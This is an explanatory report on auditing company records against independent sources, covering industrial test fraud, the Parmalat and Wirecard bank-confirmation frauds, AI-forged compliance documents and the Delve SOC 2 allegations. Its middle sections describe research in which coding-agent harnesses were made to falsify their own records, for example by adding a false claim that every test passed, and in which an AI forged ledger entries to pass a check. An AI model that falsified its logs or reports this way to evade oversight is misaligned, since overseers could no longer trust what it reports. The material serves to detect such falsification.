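| An employee's report | 2 | Daihatsu, Bradken |
| A customer or buyer | 2 | Sapa, the forged titanium papers |
| A regulator's inspection | 1 | Nissan |
| A routine outside audit | 0 | None |

This count makes internal reviews look more effective than they were. Subaru, Toyota and Kanadevia checked their records because the ministry had told their industries to do so after a scandal elsewhere. Mitsubishi Electric had carried out company-wide checks between 2016 and 2018 but did not find the false tests on train air conditioners.

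Whistleblowers, whom some AI laws now protect, had more influence than the two cases suggest. A whistleblower at Daihatsu indirectly prompted the check at Toyota. Kanadevia's check followed a report by an employee of another engine maker, IHI. At Bradken, a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards.

These eleven famous cases are not a random sample, because an auditor who catches falsification in its first month may prevent a scandal, and the case then rarely becomes well known. Even so, the long duration of these frauds is strong evidence that routine audits often miss such frauds.

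### Automatic readings and other remedies

Kobe Steel's main technical remedy was to automate the transfer of test results to certificates. The test machine sends its reading straight to a database that staff cannot edit, and software copies the figure onto the certificate. Where a person still has to type the reading, a superior checks it, and the system records any change, including the old value, the time and who made it.

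Kobe Steel planned to automate about 1,800 test machines by March 2021, according to its *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion of the Independent Quality* (2019). In the meantime, managers compared every certificate from the aluminium and copper business with the original data before shipment. Head office audited 117 sites in a year. It also made the customer's specification the only standard for approving a shipment, which removed one reason to falsify results.

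In March 2019, an outside committee concluded that Kobe Steel's reforms were on schedule. It had visited three sites and otherwise relied largely on the company's briefings. The committee did not publish how many false figures the new audits had found, so its opinion is good evidence that the company was carrying out the reforms but weak evidence that they worked.

Telling staff to stop is often not enough. At Nissan, unqualified employees kept inspecting cars after the company announced that it had fixed the problem. In 2018, Nissan and Subaru also admitted that staff had altered emissions and fuel-economy measurements.

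Automatic recording should prevent someone from changing a test result from 304 to 312 before it reaches the certificate, but it cannot ensure that the technician tested the right sample in the right way. At Sapa, staff also ran test machines too fast and cut samples incorrectly, and an automatic system would have recorded the results of those tests as they were. A metal buyer can guard against a rigged test by choosing samples at random and sending them to a laboratory the supplier does not control.

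## Checking a company's record against an independent one

An auditor who distrusts a company's log needs an independent record of the same events, much as a metal buyer can check a supplier's certificates by sending a sample to another laboratory. Hashes, signatures, checkpoints and locked storage cannot replace that record, because they protect only the entries that someone wrote.

### Two histories with the same log

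Suppose the company runs the midday test on 3 March, counts 137 harmful answers and never logs the test. The log has three entries, 037, 041 and 052, and its toy hash chain ends in 480. If the company had not run the midday test, the log would have the same entries and the same last hash, so a witness would receive the same checkpoint either way.

An auditor wants to know whether every test that day gave fewer than 100 harmful answers. Zhao's proof about omitted actions shows that the auditor cannot tell from the log, because the answer is "no" in the first history and "yes" in the second.

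To tell the two histories apart, the auditor needs a record that would differ between them. If the company rents its chips, for example, the cloud provider's usage log may show that the chips were in use at 12:10.

### Three verdicts on a month of emails

In Zhao's invented example, a firm uses an AI agent to email documents and states that "a person approves every external email". That is too vague to check, so Zhao first specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed, who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The revised claim is that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the file before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the firm in March 2026.

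Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email, and each one followed the policy.
- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
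- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing one.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and the file | Followed the policy |
| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it, and the server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no approval, and the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
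| An extra email | The gateway shows it, but the agent's log does not | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. The agent had logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the policy required an approval from the server.

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. But it lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same account, in which case the agent did nothing wrong. Zhao suggests that the gateway should record which program sent each email. This would show whether the agent sent the fourth one.

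A mismatch therefore warrants investigation but does not yet prove a violation. Zhao's proofs also assume that the gateway is accurate and that the firm cannot alter its log. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

The auditor has to compare the logs in both directions, which accountants call reconciliation. Looking up each of the gateway's emails in the agent's log exposes omissions, and the reverse check exposes emails that the agent recorded but never sent.

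Both records also need enough detail for their entries to be matched. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, no number of entries can show whether the agent complied. For example, a log might show that an agent queried a customer database but not what data it requested. Nian and colleagues also grade a log's integrity from 0 (anyone can edit it unnoticed) to 3 (it is signed). The agent's log in Zhao's case would get the top grade despite the extra email, so a buyer cannot take a high grade as a sign that a log is complete.

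### What agent frameworks record

Few agents have a second record like the gateway's. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept only a log they wrote themselves, and the other 13 kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company also found no such record in any of the 16.

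Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to aider, a harness for coding agents, and making aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote.

Records can also lose content without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one command at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts for a single command, and records neither the rejected commands nor the rejection. GPT-5.5 sent SWE-agent 412 commands over 28 runs, and 37 of them are missing from the saved records. Each record looks complete, but an auditor can't use it to learn everything the model tried to do.

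To test whether readers can notice a forged record, Dai and colleagues copied 115 genuine records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They then asked three AI models and a panel of people whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
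| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues rate Claude the best reader, although it detected only about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more but wrongly flagged about two in five genuine records as altered. If forgers had altered one record in twenty, about nine in ten of the records Gemini flagged would be genuine, as would about two in three of those Claude flagged. The forgeries were deliberately hard to spot, so readers might do better against a careless forger.

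Given the record of a task, the same models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. An auditor could easily mistake this skill for an ability to tell whether the record is genuine.

### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' solution is a ledger that the harness cannot write to. It works as follows:

1. The harness can reach the model only through a relay, which logs every request and every reply.
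2. Other software logs each program that starts on the agent's machine and each file that changes.
3. After the run, a check called the query looks for each relevant ledger entry in the harness's record. A missing entry is an omission.
4. The reverse check looks for each item in the harness's record in the ledger. An item with no match is invented or reworded.

The two checks exposed all 28 of aider's falsified records. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the matching rules before making the records. They ran three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5, then altered copies of 66 records. The checks exposed 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 invented items, 16 of 17 reworded ones and 29 of 30 omissions.

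The reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The query reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were commands that SWE-agent really had dropped. When Dai and colleagues compared each record with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so lax rules do not explain the lack of false alarms.

In an earlier test, the checks detected 109 of 115 alterations in previously unseen records, but the reverse check also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms came from harmless text that never passes between the harness and the model. After Dai and colleagues exempted such text, only one false alarm remained. Auditors should therefore expect to spend some time learning the quirks of a new kind of log before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

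Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the matching rules and asked it to forge 100 items that would pass. All 65 forgeries with new wording failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same run and passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence was somewhere in the ledger. A one-line fix stopped the record from using the same sentence twice and caught all 50 forgeries in a second round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

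### What the ledger misses

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, and that information would then appear in the ledger too. Dai and colleagues tried this by changing the output of failed software tests to a pass before the model saw it. The log of programs still held each test's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. This defence may help with the Hugging Face transcripts, where some agents made the record show one command while another ran.

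The last output of a run also never reaches the relay, because the harness does not send it back to the model. The strict test missed two alterations, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that final output. Every task was a coding job of at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for days across many machines.

The ledger's most serious limit for an audit is that it depends on the honesty of the operator who runs it. As a check on the operator, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the strict test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

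This safeguard works when a bank uses another company's model, but not when the audited company is the provider. In the July hacking exercises, OpenAI supplied the models and ran the tests. A ledger the agents could not access would have given the investigators better evidence about the agents, but the investigators would still have had to trust OpenAI. To check the company as well, an outside party would have to run the ledger or keep its own copy of each entry as it arrived.

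Two other designs offer even less independence. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) compared the logs of financial agents with a second record that the software made as each tool finished. The comparison exposed every deletion from the first log, but both records came from the same process, so a fault in that process could remove an event from both. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for every tool call. This is a good way to catch a model that invents its results, such as one that reports five search results when the receipt shows three. But a company that controls the software can also control the receipts.

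### How many events to check

If both records are digital, software can compare every entry. Sampling is useful when a person has to investigate each event or when the outside party will release only part of its list.

Suppose a gateway lists 100,000 requests for March, and the company's log is missing 1,000 of them, or 1%. The auditor draws 300 requests at random from the gateway's list and looks for each one in the company's log. Each has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing request.

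If the auditor draws the 300 requests from the company's log instead, the chance of finding a missing request is zero, because the log contains only the 99,000 requests that the company recorded. Even checking all of them would not reveal the other 1,000. In financial auditing, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, similarly warns that confirming the debts in a company's books cannot be relied on to reveal debts missing from them.

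| Share of events missing from the log | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the missing share is small, the number of draws needed to detect it is roughly three divided by that share. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident drew 100 messages from the agents' message board, more than enough to reveal that nearly a tenth of the activity was missing. If only 1% had been missing, they would have had a 63% chance of noticing.

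Sampling works badly against a company that hides one important event. If only the midday test is missing from a log of 100,000 events, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. To find such an omission, the auditor should compare the complete lists or concentrate on suspicious periods. The auditor should also obtain the company's log, or at least a checkpoint of it, before revealing which events are in the sample. Otherwise, the company could fill in the missing entries.

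### Facebook's missing users

A large gap in a company's data can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2018, Facebook announced that it would share data with academics on how people interacted with posts and links, so that they could study misinformation. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, although the company had said it covered all of them. Facebook had left out everyone without detectable political leanings.

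At least 110 researchers had received Facebook's flawed data since February 2020, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their results described only half of US users.

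Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error in August 2021. Engadget reported that Giglietto had compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content, and that the two did not match. Facebook admitted the mistake on 10 September.

A hash or signature would not have helped, because the researchers had exactly the data Facebook sent. The comparison worked even though Facebook wrote both records, because different processes had produced them and nobody had made them agree. A company that wanted to deceive researchers could have left the same users out of both.

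A mismatch between Facebook's data and a more independent source was visible before Giglietto's discovery. In July 2021, Allen, Mobius and colleagues estimated the share of clicks that went to fake news. Facebook's data gave 10%, but data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, gave 7% when restricted to the same links. Their 2022 addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* reported that Facebook's corrected data also gave 7%. Before the correction, differences between the datasets, such as the mix of phone and computer use, could also have explained the gap. An auditor who has an innocent explanation for a mismatch should therefore test it before accepting it.

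The error was probably an accident, as Facebook said. It made the company look worse by exaggerating how often its users clicked on fake news.

### Outside records of AI work

Several outside parties may hold records of an AI company's work:

| Record | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from a cloud company or model provider | Computing that no logged test explains | The purpose of the computing |
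| Log of a network gateway | Emails, payments and requests to outside websites | Anything that stays inside the company or takes another route |
| Cloud provider's activity log | Which machines started, when, and from which account | What happened inside the machines |
| Electricity meter | Large training runs | Small tests |

Bills are probably the easiest independent records to obtain. Suppose each test uses 300,000 tokens. The company's log for 3 March shows three tests, which should use 900,000 tokens, but the model provider billed the company for 1.2 million. The extra 300,000 tokens would be enough for a fourth test. The auditor can ask the company what they were used for, and there may be a good explanation, such as a demonstration for a customer.

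Power records provide only a crude check on a company's own records. Suppose a data centre uses 50 megawatts and each chip uses 700 watts. A test on eight chips adds about 0.01% to the total, too little for anyone to detect from the meter. A training run on 20,000 chips uses 14 megawatts, so a company would struggle to hide it from someone who could read the meter hour by hour.

A company that runs its own models in its own data centres has fewer of these records. It receives no bill for using its chips, and its own staff run the gateway. The electricity supplier may be the only outsider that takes regular measurements, so auditors may have to install their own monitoring.

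### Cost, privacy and collusion

Keeping a second record takes few computing resources. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and makes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. In Dai and colleagues' strict test, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and the form they used needed 2.78 times as much. People's time is likely to cost more than the computing, since someone has to persuade outsiders to supply their records and then investigate each mismatch.

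Privacy is a more serious objection. A full copy of a model's traffic includes whatever users typed, such as medical problems or trade secrets, and a second copy could also be stolen. Zhao proposes that the outside party keep only the fields needed for the verdict and limit who can see them and for how long. For the email claim, the gateway could keep the recipient and a hash of the attachment instead of the attachment itself. But an auditor who needs to know whether an agent disclosed a patient's identity may have to read the message itself. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which privacy protections would leave enough detail for an audit.

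Collusion is the hardest objection to answer. A cloud provider may not want to embarrass one of its largest customers, and it may own shares in the company or belong to the same corporate group. Auditors can reduce this risk by using several sources with different interests. To hide the midday test, the company might then have to persuade both the cloud provider and the model provider to falsify their records in ways that agree.

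Auditors should collect each record directly from the party that wrote it. If the cloud provider's log reaches the auditor through the audited company, an employee can delete an entry before passing it on. Fraudsters have similarly forged the letters in which banks confirm a company's balance.

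## Forged bank confirmations at Parmalat and Wirecard

Financial auditors routinely collect bank confirmations, independent records in which a bank reports the balance of a company's account. At Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, and Wirecard, a German payments company, auditors accepted forged confirmations of billions of euros that did not exist.

### From the auditor's request to the bank's reply

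An auditor who finds €100 million of cash in a company's books can ask the bank to confirm it. The company has a chance to interfere at every step:

| Step | How the company can interfere |
|---|---|
| The auditor picks accounts from the company's books | Invent an account, or leave out a real one |
| The auditor writes the request, and the company signs a form allowing the bank to answer | Supply a false address or an accomplice's name, or delay signing |
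| The auditor sends the request | Offer to post it, then keep it |
| A bank employee looks up the balance | Bribe the employee |
| The bank replies directly to the auditor | Forge a reply, or intercept the real one and alter it |
| The auditor compares the reply with the books | Explain away a difference, for example as a payment in transit |

If a company's books show €100 million and the bank reports a balance of €4 million, the auditor treats the other €96 million as missing until the company can account for it. The auditor trusts the bank's reply over the company's books because the bank keeps its own records and has no motive to exaggerate a balance, which is money it owes. The same steps and risks apply when an AI auditor asks a cloud provider for its usage records.

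### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

Parmalat's accounts for 2002 included €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) of cash and securities, supposedly held at Bank of America in New York. The supposed account was in the name of Bonlat Financing Corporation, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. According to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the US regulator's complaint, neither the account nor the assets existed, and Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation.

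Bonlat's auditor was the Italian arm of Grant Thornton. According to press accounts of the Italian investigation, the auditor sent its request to Bank of America through Parmalat's mail, so employees could hold it back and write the reply themselves. They reportedly scanned the bank's logo from a genuine document, added it to a false letter, and passed the page through a fax machine to make it look authentic. The forged letter was dated 6 March 2003.

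Deloitte audited the whole group and relied on Grant Thornton's work on Bonlat, so one forged page supported two firms' audits. There were other reasons for doubt, since Parmalat kept borrowing despite its supposed billions and struggled to repay a €150 million bond in early December 2003.

The SEC alleges that Parmalat privately contradicted its reported figures on 9 December, when its chairman and his son met a New York firm to discuss a possible buyout. When one of the firm's representatives remarked on the large cash balance, the son replied that the cash was not there and that Parmalat really had only €500 million. The finance chief then joined the meeting and put the company's debt at €10 billion, far more than its balance sheet showed. The next day, the firm told Parmalat that it had to disclose this publicly, and ended the talks when Parmalat's representatives would not.

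Meanwhile, Consob, the Italian securities regulator, was pressing Grant Thornton to check with the bank. Accounts differ on when the bank answered. According to Parmalat, as reported in *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, Grant Thornton asked on 17 December, and the bank replied that day that Bonlat had no account there. But The CFO's *Parmalat* reported that Bank of America had told Grant Thornton about the document as early as November. Parmalat announced the shortfall on 19 December. If Parmalat's version is right, the forgery went undetected for nine months but was exposed within a day once a request actually reached the bank.

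In July 2004, the SEC added an allegation that Parmalat had understated its debt by at least €7.9 billion. Parmalat settled without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, *Parmalat Finanziaria, S.p.A*, 2004). Italian courts later convicted the founder, Calisto Tanzi, of market-rigging and fraudulent bankruptcy.

Parmalat's auditors may have been complicit, not just careless. Italian police arrested two Grant Thornton partners in December 2003. Parmalat's new chairman sued the auditors for $10 billion and, according to Accounting Today, called the two partners "active conspirators" with management. If they were, better control of the mail would not have helped, because the people checking the bank confirmation would already have known it was false.

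### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard said that local partners processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence. Its share of the proceeds supposedly built up in bank accounts that a trustee held on its behalf, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines.

This arrangement put the trustee between the auditor and the bank. A bank normally would not discuss a trustee's account without the trustee's permission, and the trustee could offer to confirm the balance instead. In June 2020, the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank for crucial account information for more than three years. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself.

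In October 2019, the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's partner business was fictitious. Wirecard then hired KPMG to carry out a special audit. KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It also lacked adequate proof of about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. KPMG did not declare the money missing, which reassured some Wirecard supporters, but a company that really had €1 billion in the bank should be able to prove it in six months.

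By then, the money had supposedly moved to two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). Auditors received documents confirming the balances and, according to press reports, took part in video calls with people who posed as bank employees. When the audited company arranges such a call, the auditor still depends on the company to identify the people on it, so the call is little better as evidence than a letter sent by the company.

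EY finally checked with the banks directly in June 2020. Both banks, BDO and BPI, denied holding the money and said the documents were false. BDO told the central bank that a BDO marketing officer appeared to have falsified a certificate. BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents.

On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its total assets. It filed for insolvency a week later. The money did not exist, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, said the same in court, according to Particle.news' *Insolvency Administrator’s Testimony Dismantles Braun’s Wirecard Defense*.

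### The trial and the claims against EY

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich with two co-defendants since December 2022. The charges against him include gang fraud, false accounting and market manipulation. Braun denies them and says that the chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, masterminded the fraud and that he himself was a victim of it. Marsalek fled to Russia shortly before the company collapsed, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026).

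The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026). In September 2026, the judges called Braun's defence that he was a victim baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). A civil court in Munich had ordered former board members in September 2024 to pay €140 million in damages.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 in April 2023 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, which was very small compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

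Wirecard's investors have recovered very little. About 50,000 shareholders claimed around €8.5 billion in the insolvency, while other creditors claimed about €7 billion, according to Deloitte Legal (2025). In November 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ranked the shareholders' claims behind those of all other creditors. The shareholders will therefore probably get nothing from the insolvency, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). US investors dropped their case that month after telling the court there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025).

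EY is the obvious remaining source of money, but suing it has been slow. In early 2025, a Bavarian court decided to keep EY out of the investors' test case, a procedure for settling questions common to thousands of lawsuits. Deminor's *Bavarian Court Excludes EY from Wirecard Model Proceedings, Citing Jurisdictional Limits* explains that this procedure covers public information for investors, but the court reasoned that EY had given its audit opinions to Wirecard, which then published them. The decision did not clear EY of negligence, and the investors' lead lawyer said he would appeal. Almost 8,700 investors had sued by then, and another 19,000 had registered claims.

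The insolvency administrator has had more success. He is seeking €1.5 billion, and the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY in December 2025 to give him access to its Wirecard files, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. Those files should show what evidence EY asked for and what it accepted instead.

### Who controls the channel

The international standard on confirmations, the IAASB's ISA 505, makes the auditor responsible for the whole exchange. The auditor chooses who should confirm the balance, writes the request, makes sure the address is right, and sends it with instructions to reply directly to the auditor. The standard's guidance recommends testing some or all of the addresses before sending the requests. If a reply looks doubtful, for example because it came through the company, the auditor must get further evidence. However, ISA 505 does not itself require auditors to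 confirm cash balances.

The PCAOB's AS 2310 is stricter. It applies to US audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by a third party, the auditor should either obtain confirmation or see the third party's information directly, for instance by logging in to the bank's system. The audited company's internal auditors may not choose the items, send the requests or receive the replies.

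Many auditors now request bank confirmations through an electronic service such as Confirmation.com, which checks the identities of banks and audit firms before they join. The auditor selects the bank from a directory, the company authorises the request online, and the bank's staff answer within the system. The company therefore controls neither the address nor the delivery. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether a letterhead looks genuine, which AI tools have made harder. Under AS 2310, an auditor who uses such a service must assess whether its controls prevent interception and whether the company could override them.

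A fraud at the US futures broker Peregrine Financial provides good evidence that electronic confirmation services work. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the firm, rented a post-office box and printed its address on forged bank statements. When auditors wrote to the "bank", he filled in their forms and posted them back. In 2012, the industry's self-regulator switched to electronic confirmations, and the fraud collapsed within days. It had lasted for nearly twenty years and totalled about $215 million.

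### Would the repairs have stopped either fraud?

An electronic request would almost certainly have exposed Parmalat's forgery, provided the auditors were honest, because Bank of America was a real bank with reliable records and no Bonlat account. But auditing standards in 2003 already required auditors to control their own confirmation requests. If the press accounts are right, following that rule would have been enough to expose the forgery.

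Wirecard is a harder case because the trustee was a plausible party to ask. An auditor could choose the trustee, check his address, write to him directly and receive his reply unopened, yet still have no evidence from the bank. ISA 505 was in force throughout the years in question, and Germany had an equivalent standard, so better-worded rules on sending and receiving letters would not have solved this problem. AS 2310 would have given the auditor a stronger reason to insist on information from the bank itself, although an auditor who regarded the trustee as the third party holding the cash might still have accepted his reply alone.

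An electronic service would have helped only if the banks belonged to it and the trustee authorised the request. A refusal would at least have been a warning. The service would also have sent the question to staff each bank had appointed to answer it, rather than to a branch employee chosen by Wirecard's associates. This matters for BDO, where the alleged false certificate came from an actual employee.

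Auditors can also ask a company to move some of the money. If Wirecard had controlled €1.9 billion, it could have transferred a few hundred million euros to an account at a German bank that EY knew. EY reportedly asked for such a transfer in 2020, and the money never arrived. A transfer is a better test than a confirmation letter, which can be forged, although a company could still borrow the money for a few days.

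### When the customer is a sham

Confirmation is weakest when the outside party appears genuine but secretly works with the company. US prosecutors allege such an arrangement at iLearningEngines, a Maryland company that sold AI software for training and business automation. An indictment unsealed on 17 April 2026 accuses its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, of fabricating "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue, according to Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026).

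iLearningEngines reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023. Prosecutors say that at least 90% of this, or about $379 million, was false. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), many customers were allegedly shell companies that belonged to employees, friends or relatives. iLearningEngines allegedly sent them money from investors and lenders, which they returned as payment for software.

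In a $10 million round trip, for example, both the customer's and iLearningEngines' bank statements show a real payment to the company. If an auditor writes to the customer, the letter reaches the right address and the customer confirms the contract. Controlling how the confirmation is sent and returned doesn't help, because the customer itself makes the false statement. Demanding that the money be moved would not expose the fraud either, because the money does move.

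To expose the scheme, an auditor has to find out who owns the customer and where its money came from. Prosecutors say the defendants blocked one such check by telling the auditor they had no access to a customer's financial statements, although they controlled that customer. The auditor could also look for signs that anyone used the product. iLearningEngines claimed about 4.4 million licensed users, whose activity should have produced logins, support requests and a large computing bill.

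In August 2024, four months after the company listed on the Nasdaq, an investment research firm accused it of inventing customers, and its share price fell by more than half. The defendants then allegedly sent a lender a false confirmation of a contract. The company filed for bankruptcy that December. Walter (2026), in *How A Founder's AI Pitch Deck Can Become A Crime Scene*, notes that the charges remain allegations and that the most serious one carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

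False confirmations can come from real businesses as well as shell companies. The SEC alleged in its *Complaint* against Gary Bell and three other men that they had signed and returned materially false confirmation letters about US Foodservice, a food distributor. Suppliers may agree to sign such letters to keep a large customer.

An AI company could similarly arrange for a friendly testing laboratory to confirm a safety result that the company never obtained. An auditor who receives such a confirmation should ask who owns the laboratory and how much of its income comes from the company.

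## Compliance documents fabricated with generative AI

Parmalat's forgers reportedly needed a scanner and a fax machine to produce one convincing bank letter. A company can now use generative AI to make a plausible policy, meeting minutes, screenshot, invoice or log in seconds.

### Forgeries that agree with each other

Suppose the company tells an auditor that its safety committee met on 4 March to discuss the midday result of 137, although no such meeting took place. The auditor asks for the minutes, the invitation, the slides, the follow-up emails and the revised policy. The names, dates, job titles and version numbers must match across all of these documents. A set of 20 documents contains 190 pairs that could contradict each other (20 × 19 / 2).

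Forgers used to make mistakes with details such as fonts. In 2017, Pakistani investigators challenged a trust deed dated February 2006 because it was in Calibri, which Microsoft did not release commercially until 2007.

A language model can read a full set of compliance documents, list the contradictions and rewrite the documents until none remain. It can also give each supposed author a different writing style. An auditor should therefore give little weight to agreement among a company's own documents. Agreement with outside records is still good evidence, because the model cannot change them. For example, if the documents describe a committee video call that never took place, the video provider's log will have no record of it.

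### Fake receipts and AI detectors

The best figures on AI-made documents concern expense receipts. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had seen that September, compared with none the year before. The figure covers only fakes that AppZen caught, so the true share could be higher if AI-made fakes are harder to catch than other fakes. AppZen also profits from concern about the problem. There seems to be no comparable figure for policies, minutes or logs.

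Careful reading is a weak defence, since people noticed only 37% of the altered agent records in Dai and colleagues' test. Software that detects AI-written text has improved. None of the 14 detectors that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested in 2023 reached 80% accuracy. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on longer passages.

Even with a perfect detector of AI-generated text, an auditor could not determine whether a document is true. Many honest companies use AI to draft policies or tidy up the minutes of real meetings, and a dishonest manager can type false minutes by hand.

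### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of faking its clients' security compliance. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often demand a SOC 2 report before they buy. A Type II report covers how well the security measures, called controls, worked over a period such as three months.

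In *Delve*, the accuser, DeepDelver (2026), claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have pooled evidence with people at others. Much of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same stock sentence about security software, and 492 contained another sentence with the same grammatical mistake. The shared stock sentence does not by itself show that the 493 reports were otherwise identical.

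More seriously, some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its business. Drafts also contained keyboard-mashed test entries from the spreadsheet, such as "sdf", which suggests that a script wrote the drafts. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened and marked security checks as passed for employees who had not done them.

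Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied faking anything. Delve said it gives customers a draft to edit, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It said the ready-made minutes are templates that customers must revise, and that common standards naturally lead to similar wording.

That explains why two reports might describe the same controls in the same words. It does not explain identical test results. All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor could not test four controls, each time for the same reason:

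| Control | Reason given in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
| Responding to security incidents | No incidents |
| Telling staff about changes in key roles | No significant changes |
| Holding insurance against cyberattacks | No cyber incidents |
| Deleting the data of customers who leave | No customers left |

The third reason makes no sense, because an auditor can check for insurance by reading the policy. The fourth is implausible across so many companies. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, the chance would be about 7%.

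The identical results are strong evidence that someone wrote them in advance, but they do not prove that the auditors signed without testing anything, because an auditor could correct a draft. DeepDelver compared drafts with published final reports for companies including the payments firm Ziina, and found that the only change was the auditor's digital signature. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence of whether they did any testing, as would logs of which files they opened on Delve's platform.

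### How much of it was AI

Delve advertised its product as "AI-native", but DeepDelver said it had practically no real AI and was mostly templates and forms. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, replied that the accuser had admitted Delve's AI answered 70% of a customer's security questionnaire.

According to DeepDelver, many of those answers were false because the AI took them from policies that the client had adopted from Delve's templates. The answers sent to the customer described a 200-hour penetration test (a hired attempt to break into a system) that had never happened. If DeepDelver is right, the AI copied a false statement into a new document, and the two documents then appeared to confirm each other.

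The affair is therefore poor evidence of how common AI forgery is, but it suggests how AI could hide this kind of fraud. A language model could have reworded the stock sentences for each client, so a search for repeated text would have found very little.

### What happened next

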